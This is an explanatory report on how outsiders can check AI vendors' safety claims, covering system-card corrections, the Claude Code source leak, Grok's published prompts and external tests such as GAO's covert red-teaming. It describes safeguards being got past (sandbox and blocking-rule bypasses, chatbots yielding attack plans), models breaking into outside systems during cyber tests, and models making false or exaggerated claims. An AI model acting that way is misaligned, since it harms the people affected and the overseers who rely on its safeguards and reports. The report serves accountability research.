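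An outsider can check the replacement fairly easily. Anthropic says that users of the web, desktop and mobile apps see a notice naming the model that handled their request, and that API customers receive a refusal with a stated category, unless they have opted in to an automatic switch, which then appears in the response. A tester could send requests on the listed topics and look for these signals. If a request goes through without one, the classifier may have missed it, or Anthropic may not count it as the kind of work the safeguard is for.

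The entry is also a good example of disclosing a change, because it is dated and names the safeguard. But a customer who later wants to know why Fable 5 behaved as it did in its first two days would do better with a saved copy of the original card.

Anthropic made a second round of corrections on June 25. It changed the alignment risk rating in the card's opening summary from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section, where the rating was already "very low". A reader could have spotted the contradiction in the earlier version. In August, Anthropic raised the rating back to "low", explaining in the system card for Fable 5.1 that it had become less certain after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Someone who compared only the summaries would see the risk fall and then rise within three months, although Anthropic had revised its judgement only once, in August.

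Anthropic also corrected its account of BenchCAD, which tests the model's abilities rather than its safety. It had described a grading change that it hadn't yet made when it ran the published tests. The same mistake in a safety test would be serious, because a stricter or looser grader can change the refusal rate even if the model stays the same. Outsiders could have found the BenchCAD error only by reproducing the test closely enough to notice that the scores didn't fit the description.

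A reader found another apparent mistake in the Mythos Preview card. A chart labelled "Dishonesty rate" gives Mythos Preview the highest score, 80%, but the chart's title and the surrounding text suggest that it shows how often the models were honest. The reader thought a chart of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) had the same problem. He checked by uploading the card to Opus 4.6 and asking it to look for issues in the charts, and it flagged both. Anthropic's April 8 changelog lists no correction to either chart. The mistake is probably in the labels rather than the data, and a vendor could catch most errors of this kind by running the same check before publishing.

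### Errors that only the vendor can report

Outsiders found the mislabelled chart and the mismatch between OpenAI's two documents by noticing contradictions in public material. The exposed reasoning came from a mistake in the training code, and nothing in the documents looked wrong. Apart from METR's questions about Opus 4, the public learned of the training errors because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found.

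Anthropic also disclosed a lapse in its bioweapon filters, which are meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters had not run on some conversations between May 2025 and April 2026 with contractors who were giving feedback on the models. According to Mowshowitz, the contractors' traffic skipped the filters because it carried an "internal use" flag, and about 50,000 people were involved.

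A customer testing the product would have found nothing wrong, because customers' requests did go through the filters. In June 2026, two months after the gap closed, Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5 card that these filters "have been deployed with all recent frontier models". The sentence is defensible if it refers to the products on sale, but readers could easily take it to cover everyone using the models. Readers learned of the exception in August, when Anthropic published its Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main worry was that there might be other similar gaps.

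In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The office of US Rep. Casar then criticized the company in a letter that cited its own answers. The first incident had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic had begun reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

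This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring, but a count of public criticisms is a bad way to compare vendors. Suppose two companies each make 20 comparable mistakes in a year, and one publishes 15 while the other publishes two. The first will appear more than seven times as careless. If customers and legislators react to the totals, both companies have a reason to publish less. Such a count also leaves out a benefit of disclosure. Judging by the dates in the congressional letter, OpenAI's admission seems to have prompted Anthropic to look for the same problem in its own records.

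Candour doesn't prove that a vendor has disclosed everything, either. The August report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. His view depended on Anthropic not leaving out the worst, which nobody outside can confirm from the report. The exposure figures are still more useful than a bare admission because they cover several models and give the share of episodes affected, so a later report can show whether the new controls worked.

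A vendor that has published no corrections on some point is harder to judge, because it may have made no mistakes, not looked for them, or found some and kept quiet. Outsiders then need other evidence. Redwood had such evidence when it credited OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of training pressure. In published research on OpenAI's o3 model, the reasoning contained open statements of intent to misbehave, as one would expect if training had not taught the model to leave them out.

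## What source code and published prompts show

Source code, system prompts and model weights are parts of the product, whereas a system card only describes it. An outsider who can inspect these parts can find mistakes without waiting for the vendor to report them, and can learn things that ordinary testing would miss.

Much of the evidence comes from coding agents. A coding agent combines a model with a program that lets it read and change files and run commands on the user's computer. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven such agents. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, a second model can review commands that would otherwise need the user's approval. If that model takes too long or returns a garbled verdict, the code blocks the command. Without the source code, a tester could observe this only by making the second model fail, which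 a customer usually has no way to do.

Source code can be misread, though. The code of another agent, OpenCode, uses the word "sandbox" for a separate working copy of a project. The word normally means a barrier that limits what a program can reach, and someone who only searched the code for it would wrongly conclude that OpenCode has one. Barbaste and colleagues made a smaller mistake in the first edition of their study, where they named the wrong language for Codex's permission rules. They corrected it three months later.

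Code also shows what kind of safeguard a vendor is talking about. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an instruction in a project file as only a preference, a permission rule as a control, and a sandbox as a boundary in the operating system. Suppose a clinic doesn't want Helper to delete patient records. If the clinic writes this as an instruction, the model may ignore it. With a permission rule, the program around the model should refuse the command. With a sandbox, the command could run but not reach the records. A brochure could describe any of the three as "Helper is prevented from deleting records".

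### The Claude Code leak

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. Users normally received the program in a compressed form that is hard to read, but version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's cloud storage. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, found the source map and posted about it on X. Anthropic soon withdrew the package, but *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times.

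Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging and said it had exposed no customer data. It was the second leak of Claude Code's source in just over a year. Fortune (2026) quoted a suggestion that someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. Outsiders can't check either account from the leaked files, which contain the program but no record of how staff released it.

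The leak was most informative about the permission system. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens when a user asks for help with a failing software test. Claude can't run the test itself, so it sends a request to the surrounding program, which first checks the request against the user's rules. A rule that denies an action overrides a rule that requires asking the user, which overrides a rule that allows the action. This holds even if the allowing rule is more specific, so a user who blocks all shell commands can't make an exception for one harmless command. If no rule applies, the program normally asks the user.

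Liu and colleagues count seven layers of protection in Claude Code, any of which can stop an action. Some are optional, including the sandbox and a classifier that checks commands in automatic mode. The layers are also not fully independent, because pressure to keep the program fast can weaken several at once. A buyer told that a product has seven layers of protection would need to ask which ones are on by default.

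The code can't show how people respond to a safeguard. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but a safeguard that relies on the user's judgment is weaker than it looks in the code if the user isn't paying attention.

Customers who tested the public version would also have missed some ways it differs from the version for Anthropic's staff. The classifier uses one permissions template for outside users and another for employees, and employees get additional tools. The existence of two templates doesn't show which is stricter. But the difference matters if a vendor cites its own engineers' experience as evidence that a product is safe, because the engineers may be using a different configuration.

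Other differences come from switches that the company sets when it builds the program from source code. These can remove whole features, so two versions built from the same source can work differently. *Inside Claude Code* describes several features that Anthropic had switched off in the public version, including an agent that would run constantly in the background. A safeguard can be missing from the customer's copy for the same reason, even though its code is in the source.

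The leaked files also contained test results that Anthropic had not published. *Inside Claude Code* reports that one version of a model code-named Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, up from 16.7% for an earlier version. Outsiders can conclude little from these figures without knowing what the test was. The model's identity is also uncertain. *Inside Claude Code* calls Capybara a variant of Claude 4.6, while a draft announcement obtained by Fortune describes it as a new tier of model above Opus.

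Within days of the leak, the security firm Adversa AI found that Claude Code did not always enforce users' blocking rules, SecurityWeek reported in *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026).

Users can't confirm from Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code alone which version fixed this flaw, because no entry mentions Adversa or clearly describes its finding. Notebookcheck's *Claude Code leak* (2026) attributes the fix to version 2.1.90, whose release notes mention a problem with blocking rules. But the changelog lists that correction under PowerShell, a command line used mainly on Windows, while Adversa's finding concerned a different one, Bash. Version 2.1.98, from April 9, is a better match because it corrects several faults in the permission checks for Bash, including one that weakened blocking rules.

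An open repository made it easier to trace another security fix, which the release notes left out. Researchers reported a way around Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic replied that it had already found and fixed the problem. Anthropic publishes the code for the sandbox, a separate component, and the public repository contains the fix, dated March 27. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, the fix reached users in version 2.1.88, but Anthropic didn't mention it in the release notes. The changelog has no entry for 2.1.88, perhaps because Anthropic withdrew that version after the leak, and the entry for the next version doesn't mention the sandbox.

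The leaked source is now old. Barbaste and colleagues were still using it in July 2026, when Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206, and they warn that the current product may differ from it. In April, Anthropic also began shipping Claude Code as a native binary instead of JavaScript, which generally makes a program harder to inspect.

### Grok's published system prompts

xAI published its system prompts deliberately, after a public failure. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt. It then put Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised regular updates, according to a July 2025 comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The company had given a similar explanation that February,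 when Grok briefly suppressed answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation.

A public repository should make such changes easier to find, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of each file and lets anyone compare them line by line. But the repository shows only the text that the company uploads. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic messages, which xAI blamed on a system prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts.

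Willison thought xAI's manual process for updating the repository was inadequate and recommended automatic updates whenever a new prompt goes live. Someone at xAI may have forgotten to upload the change, or the company may have left the line out on purpose. The repository doesn't show which. Outsiders could identify the missing line because xAI had quoted it, and without that admission the published history would have looked complete.

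Even an up-to-date repository can leave out part of what the model receives. xAI's files include templates, which can contain slots that software fills in when it sends the prompt to the model. Suppose the published template for an assistant called Helper reads "You are Helper. Today's date is [date]. [Extra instructions]". The vendor could fill the last slot with "Do not mention last week's security breach". Readers would see that the slot exists but not what went into it. To check the whole prompt, they would also need the code that fills the slots and a record of the values it used.

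Asking the model for its prompt is an unreliable way to fill such gaps. In July 2025, an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, available only on a $300-a-month plan, refused to show its prompt and confirmed that it had instructions not to. Willison first took this as a retreat from xAI's openness, since an xAI employee had earlier said that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected. He later added that the chat window may have failed to display the prompt because of the formatting tags in it, and that when Heavy did show some text, it may have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search. Willison concluded that outsiders couldn't tell what had happened, because xAI had disclosed too little about how Heavy produces its answers.

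The repository was more useful when xAI announced a change and published it at the same time. In mid-July, the company said that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, had been searching for what Musk or xAI thought. Willison (2025) found the correction on GitHub, where a new line told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Users could then test the change by asking Grok for opinions and seeing whether it still searched for Musk's. The new line alone couldn't show this, because a model may not follow its system prompt.

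### What other vendors publish

Of the seven companies the Future of Life Institute compared, Anthropic was the only other one that published the prompts for its main chat product. It has published them for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes. As of July 2025, the published prompts did not cover the API. They also left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which explain what each tool does and can contain further instructions. A reader could therefore see Anthropic's general guidance on a topic but miss a rule about which web pages Claude may search for. Like xAI's repository, the published text is the vendor's own statement of what it uses.

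OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their leading products at the time. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of how users see system prompts, says that most developers keep their prompts confidential and that some tell their models not to reveal them. Some companies, including xAI, began publishing their prompts only after public pressure.

Researchers often work with leaked prompts. *AISPA* (2026), which audits the system prompts of commercial AI products, took its material from public collections on GitHub. It compared copies of the same product's prompt in several collections and found that they largely agreed. That is some evidence that the text is genuine, although collectors may have copied from one another. Even if every prompt is genuine, vendors may have changed their prompts after they leaked, and products with easily extracted prompts are probably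 overrepresented.

A leaked prompt is most useful when compared with a published one. If users extract the same text from the live product on several dates and it matches the prompt in the vendor's repository, the vendor's account becomes more believable. If the extracted text contains an additional rule, outsiders can ask the vendor why the published prompt omits it.

### Open code, open weights and open prompts

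Vendors use the term "open source" loosely, and may publish one part of a product while leaving the others hidden. Calling a product "open source" therefore may not settle doubts about its safety, though people often say that making it so could.

| What the vendor publishes | What an outsider can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Which checks the program makes, in what order, and what happens when one fails | Software on the vendor's servers, and settings the vendor changes remotely |
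| Weights | What the model does without a filter or system prompt, and what it can do once its refusals are removed | The prompt, filters and routing of the vendor's hosted product |
| Prompts | What the vendor tells the model to do, and how this changes between versions | Text that software adds later, and whether the model follows the instructions |

With open weights, a researcher can remove a model's refusals and then test it for dangerous abilities, which would otherwise require inside access. The researcher can also keep a copy of the weights, so the vendor can't change the model during the tests.

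Results from testing a downloaded model may still not apply to the vendor's own website. If Helper's weights were public, a researcher might find that the downloaded model writes the attack on the clinic's login page every time, but a filter on the website might block every such request. Or the downloaded model might refuse, while the same model on the website complies because its system prompt tells it to treat every user as an authorised security tester. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI published the weights of their leading models but not the prompts for their own hosted services, according to the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

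Reading source code is a good way to check products that run on the customer's computer, such as coding agents. Barbaste and colleagues could compare sandboxes because most of the agents in their study had public source code. A buyer could hardly have made this comparison from the vendors' marketing. Codex could restrict commands on Linux, macOS and Windows, Claude Code offered a sandbox that users had to turn on, and Aider ran commands directly with no sandbox.

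A vendor can also stop publishing its code. Google developed its coding agent, Gemini CLI, as open source, but in 2026 it announced a successor, Antigravity CLI, whose source it does not publish. Google ended Gemini CLI's service for its consumer plans in June, although some business customers kept access. Outsiders can still read the old code, but they can't use it to determine what safeguards the new product has.

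### Reproducible builds

Even when the source code is public, customers usually receive a finished package. A build, the process of turning source code into a package, is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets a bit-for-bit identical package.

Suppose Helper's vendor publishes its source code, the exact version of every tool used to build Helper, and the build settings. An outsider can then build the package on her own computer and compare its hash with the hash of the package customers download. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one character of the file changes.) If the hashes match, the two packages are almost certainly identical, so the customers' copy contains only what the published code, tools and settings produce. If the vendor had quietly turned off a safeguard in the customers' copy, the hashes would differ.

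Two builds of the same code can differ because build tools often write the date or a folder name into the package, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the vendor cheated. Developers have to remove these differences before the comparison is useful. Even if the packages match, the published code may contain mistakes, and a tampered build tool could insert the same hidden code into both packages.

Faults can arise between source code and the shipped package. In at least one of the two forms in which Anthropic distributed Claude Code, a block in the Linux sandbox wasn't working because a helper program it needed was missing. Anthropic restored the block in April 2026 by including the program in both forms. A reproducible build wouldn't have caught the fault automatically, since an outsider following the same build instructions would have left out the same program. But the outsider would have had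 the full instructions, and could have noticed that the sandbox called a program that wasn't in the package.

Vendors can also change a product's behavior through remote settings. Liu and colleagues found that one of Claude Code's error-recovery functions depends on a switch from GrowthBook, a service companies use to turn features on and off. If the vendor changes such a setting, a package that matches the public source exactly can still behave differently a week later. An outsider would also need a log of those settings.

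Reproducible builds don't work for model weights in practice. Someone would have to repeat the training, which for a leading model is extremely expensive and requires data that vendors rarely publish. Even then, tiny differences in the order of the calculations could lead to different weights.

Published source code and prompts don't show what is running on a vendor's server. A customer who uses an AI assistant through a website receives only its answers, so they have no software package to compare with the published code. The vendor could publish code with a strict filter and run an older version without it. Checking this requires evidence from the server itself, such as attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running.

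### Whether publishing safeguards helps attackers

Vendors object that publishing safeguards makes them easier to defeat. The Claude Code leak gives this argument some support. Melissa Bischoping, of the security company Tanium, told SecurityWeek that the code gave meaningful insight into how the tool enforces permissions and resists abuse. She also warned that attackers could use the code to build convincing imitations that steal passwords or install malicious software.

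Trend Micro, another security company, found that within 24 hours of the leak criminals were offering fake downloads of the "leaked" Claude Code. But these attacks relied mainly on the publicity, and the same groups had been using other AI products as bait since at least February. If Anthropic had published the code itself, developers would have had an official copy and less reason to download one from a stranger.

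The usual reply comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in the 19th century that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers apply the same idea to software, because secrets about its design tend to get out. For example, Axios notes that outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak, so a determined attacker could already have studied its permission checks. The leak made that work much easier for everyone, including the researchers who reported that blocking rules sometimes failed.

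The way the code came out still mattered, because Anthropic had no chance to invite a review first and the fault became public before users could be confident of a fix. A planned release could start with a private review and a deadline for repairs. That would reduce the danger to users, though the commercial objection would remain, since competitors would still learn how the product works.

Kerckhoffs's argument works well for permission rules and sandboxes. If a rule fails to block a command, a programmer can correct the code, and everyone can check the correction. The argument is weaker for filters that are themselves trained models, which have no secret key and always make some mistakes. An attacker with a copy of such a filter's weights could try millions of rewordings on a private computer until one got through. On the vendor's own service, the vendor can log the attempts and close the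 attacker's account.

A vendor can keep a filter's weights private and still disclose which topics the filter covers, which products and groups of users it applies to, and how often it fails on a described set of tests. Attackers would gain little from learning that a filter runs on the website but not on the API, since they could find that out by trying both. A hospital choosing between the two would want to know before signing a contract.

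## Testing the finished product from outside

A customer who can't see what is running on a vendor's server can still use the product and compare what it does with the advertising. Researchers, consumer groups, reporters and government auditors have all tested AI products this way. A few hundred tests, or even one, can disprove a sweeping promise, but showing that a promise is true usually takes far more.

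### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

After lawyers got into trouble for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, legal publishers began selling AI research tools that they said didn't have this problem. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters said that hallucinations in the AI tool for its legal database, Westlaw, had fallen to "nearly zero". Both companies credited retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

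Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools, and GPT-4 for comparison, on more than 200 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't later drop those the tools answered well, and they reviewed the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement, and as incomplete if it failed to address the question or lacked proper citations.

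The last column of this table is calculated from the study's figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | about 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | about 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | under 25% | about 17% | over 40% |

Ask Practical Law AI seems to match Lexis+ AI in the third column, but only because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. When it gave a complete answer, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw's tool. A vendor could lower its product's hallucination rate by making the product refuse more often.

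All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, so the results would have supported a claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations, but they clearly contradicted "nearly zero". LexisNexis could defend its wording, because it promised hallucination-free *citations*, and a citation can lead to a real case that no longer states the law. In one early trial, which the researchers left out of their results, Lexis+ AI relied on an abortion ruling that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The case exists, but a lawyer who trusted the answer would have been wrong about the law. The researchers point out that the vendors often left "hallucination" undefined, so buyers had no way to know that the promise might be this narrow.

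The researchers also quote a promise that CoCounsel, a tool from Casetext, "does not make up facts". They did not test CoCounsel, so the study neither supports nor refutes that claim.

### How many tests a claim needs

A single hallucinated citation would have refuted the claim "100% hallucination-free", so about 200 questions were plenty. They also gave a usable estimate of the failure rate on questions of that kind. With 200 questions and a measured rate of 17%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 23%.

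A clean result would have been much less informative. If a product fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1.5%, it will pass 200 tests in a row about 5% of the time. So a tester who sees 200 clean results can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, but can't rule out a rate of 1%.

The earlier rule of thumb, three divided by the number of tests, comes from the same formula. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

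Some vendors advertise failure rates far too low for a small test to confirm. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals, claimed fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000. An outside tester would need about 300,000 clean results to support that figure. Checking them at two minutes each would take an expert 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. If one failure turned up, the tester would need about 475,000 results in total to support the same figure.

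The next table shows how unequal the two tasks are. The middle column gives the number of failures in 200 tests that would be strong evidence against the claim. By strong evidence, we mean that if the claim were true, that many failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Claimed failure rate | Failures in 200 tests that count against it | Clean tests needed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | No number is enough |
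| Below 1 in 100,000 | 1 | About 300,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2 | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 6 | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 20 | 16 | About 60 |

These numbers assume that the tests are independent. Sending 20 prompts ten times each provides less evidence than sending 200 different prompts, because a product that handles a prompt well once will probably do so again. The numbers also assume perfect scoring. If a grader wrongly marks one good answer in 1,000 as a failure, 300,000 tests will produce about 300 false alarms, far more than the three or fewer real failures that the claim allows.

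The tests also have to resemble the use the claim covers. Magesh and colleagues wrote their questions to find weaknesses, so 17% isn't necessarily the rate a lawyer would see in a normal week. Their result still contradicts a claim of "100%", which makes no exception for hard questions. To measure the everyday rate, an outsider would need a random sample of lawyers' real questions, which the vendors hold.

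### Consent checks in voice-cloning software

Outsiders can check other safeguards with hardly any statistics. Voice-cloning software can imitate a person from a recording, and scammers have used such imitations to pose as relatives in distress. NBC Miami quotes one company as saying it had "robust safeguards" against misuse. An outsider can test part of that claim by trying to clone a voice and noting what the software requires.

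The nonprofit Consumer Reports tested voice cloning products from six companies. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that these four companies failed to take basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning.

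Resemble AI and Descript asked more of users, but the testers easily got past Resemble AI's check. Descript required the user to record a statement of consent. News reports disagree about how well this worked: NBC Miami calls it somewhat effective, while IT Brew calls it easy to bypass. Whether Descript's check passes depends on how much effort the tester expects a scammer to make.

One company replied that it already used other safeguards, including customer screening and a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. The reply doesn't contradict the test, because blocking famous voices wouldn't protect an ordinary employee, or the grandson whose voice a scammer copies to ask his grandmother for money. The test also doesn't show how well the block works on politicians. Screening is harder to check from outside, since a company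 may do it where customers can't see it.

### Grok's limits on altered photographs

In January 2026, after worldwide anger over sexualised images that Grok had made of women and some children, xAI announced new limits. The company said technical measures now stopped "the Grok account" from editing photos of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing. The statement refers to the account that posts publicly on X, Elon Musk's social network, but readers could easily take it to cover all of Grok, as Bloomberg did in its headline *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

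Nine reporters in the US and the UK tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, they uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people in the photos hadn't consented.

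Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45, the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests, which shows that a chatbot could reliably turn them down.

Meanwhile, Grok's public account had stopped producing images in such large numbers. xAI's statement may therefore have been accurate for the account it named, while the company's chatbot kept doing what many people thought it had stopped doing. A tester who tried only the public account would have reported that the limits worked, and one who tried only the chatbot might have called the announcement a lie.

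A delayed rollout could explain Grok's compliance in the first batch of requests, which went out on the day of xAI's announcement, but not in the second, from January 27 and 28, when Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests. The compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, and Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed something. Chance is a reasonable explanation for the drop, since a gap at least this wide would appear in roughly one in ten to one in six comparisons even if nothing had changed, depending on the statistical test. The evidence of a change is weaker still because some requests were follow-ups in the same conversation.

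Scoring the refusals was also difficult. Across the two batches, 24 requests produced no sexualised image of the person, but Grok called the request inappropriate for only seven of them. In others it gave a generic error, didn't respond, or showed a different person. Some of these may have been safeguards and others ordinary faults, so Grok may have deliberately refused less often than the totals suggest.

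xAI didn't explain any of this. It repeatedly sent Reuters the reply "Legacy Media Lies" and didn't say what it had changed between the two batches.

A think tank instead examined images that Grok's users had made. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that an overwhelming majority of the images in a mid-January analysis showed nudity or sexual activity. This is evidence of how people were using Grok, which the reporters' requests couldn't provide. It is weaker evidence about whether xAI kept its promise, because an explicit picture of an invented character wouldn't break a rule about real people.

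### Protections for teenagers

Vendors also promise that their chatbots treat teenagers more carefully than adults. Starting in November 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran hundreds of tests on ten popular chatbots, posing as teenagers who were planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten gave actionable help, according to *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026), published by the military news site SOFX.

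The result is bad for any vendor that had promised its chatbot wouldn't help, if that chatbot was among the eight. But a count of chatbots doesn't show how often each one failed, which a parent choosing between them would want to know. It also doesn't show whether the protections for teens failed. A chatbot that helps a 15-year-old plan an attack may treat adults the same way, in which case it may have no special protections for teens. To find out, testers would have to send the same messages from adult accounts.

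Testers would also have to know how the product determines that a user is young. If the vendor's protections depend on the birth date in the account, a tester who mentions being 15 in an adult account isn't testing those protections. The test is still worth running because teenagers may use adult accounts, but the vendor could fairly say that it never promised protection there.

Parental controls need a different kind of test because part of what they do happens on someone else's phone. Suppose the vendor of Helper says that parents receive an alert within an hour if their child discusses self-harm. A tester could link a parent's account to a child's, run 50 scripted conversations and record when each alert arrives. If ten never arrive, the product misses between about 11% and 33% of conversations like those in the script. The tester should also include some harmless conversations, since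 a product that sends an alert about every conversation would otherwise score perfectly, even though parents would soon ignore the alerts.

### The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one scenario. GAO labels the chatbots A to D without saying which is which, and it withholds the prompts.

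Each of the four chatbots took less than 12 hours to provide information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Two gave plans for a vehicle bomb, one for a drone attack on substations and one for a firearms attack on substations. All named specific targets, and three suggested when to strike. Every chatbot's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request, removing text or suspending the account, but GAO got past them each time.

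*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They had decided in advance to stop when a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. Without a rule like this, testers could keep trying, and a chatbot's failure might only show that they were more patient than any real attacker.

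GAO also scored the plans with unusual care. Its investigators consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, visited some of the suggested places and checked whether they could obtain the materials, but they didn't build a device. According to Brinsa, GAO called a plan viable if someone with the chatbot's information could probably carry it out, which doesn't mean the attack would succeed. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong places and that high walls would have blocked the view in another.

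GAO acknowledges in its summary that the information wasn't new, but says the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. How much harm the chatbots could add depends heavily on that comparison. The most direct way to test it would be to give the same task to people who had only a search engine.

The companies disputed the interpretation of the result more than the result itself. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models. That objection is fair if anyone uses the report to rank them, because GAO ran the experiment only once with each chatbot, as ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite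 safeguards* (2026) confirms. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 5% to 100%. Even if all four chatbots were equally easy to misuse, four successes in four attempts would show only that the rate was above about 47%.

The companies also counted differently. One told GAO that about a third of its chatbot's responses to more than 300 prompts were benign answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who spoke for GAO on the report, replied that this was almost "showing off their safeguards", but that the investigators had still got what they wanted. OpenAI similarly said that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and that three fell short of its current policies, according to Brinsa.

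Even if a safeguard fails on only 0.9% of attempts (three in 325), someone who makes 325 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one failure, assuming the failures are independent. This is the 3/n rule applied to an attacker. OpenAI's figure and GAO's finding can therefore both be true. A vendor that advertises the share of *responses* that are safe should also report how often a person who keeps trying gets what they want, since that is the number that matters for a deliberate attack.

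GAO's finding contradicts less of the companies' advertising than the headlines suggest. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming any one of them can fail, and adds layers to make misuse less likely. One working attack is consistent with that, though it would refute a claim that the product cannot help with an attack. If GAO's investigators were no more skilled than the people they pretended to be, it would also refute a claim that getting past the safeguards takes an expert.

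The test also ended too early to measure some of the layers. After the tests, one company suspended the undercover account, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. Suspending an account after the user has received the plan doesn't remove their access to it, though it could still be useful if the company also alerted the police. An outsider who isn't really planning an attack has no good way to test that.

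### Products that change after the test

Google pointed out to GAO that the tests had used earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since. GAO published its report in November, more than half a year after testing began. The legal study is even more dated. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), on the legal research site LLRX, warns that the study seems to cover older versions of the products and that lawyers should read it with caution.

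A vendor's statement that it has improved a product since a test is itself a safety claim, and the best evidence for it would be a second run of the same test. GAO could repeat its tests with the prompts it kept private, and publish only whether each chatbot still failed. Reuters' second batch was a small version of this. If the old questions are public, a rerun should include some private ones too, in case the vendor has tuned the product to the published list. A rerun works best if the tester has recorded the date, the subscription and the country as well as the prompts. The country matters for Grok because X said that some restrictions applied only in places where the images were illegal, and didn't name those places. Reruns are harder for legal tools, which Magesh and colleagues say have much more restrictive conditions of use than other AI products.

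### Models that may recognise a test

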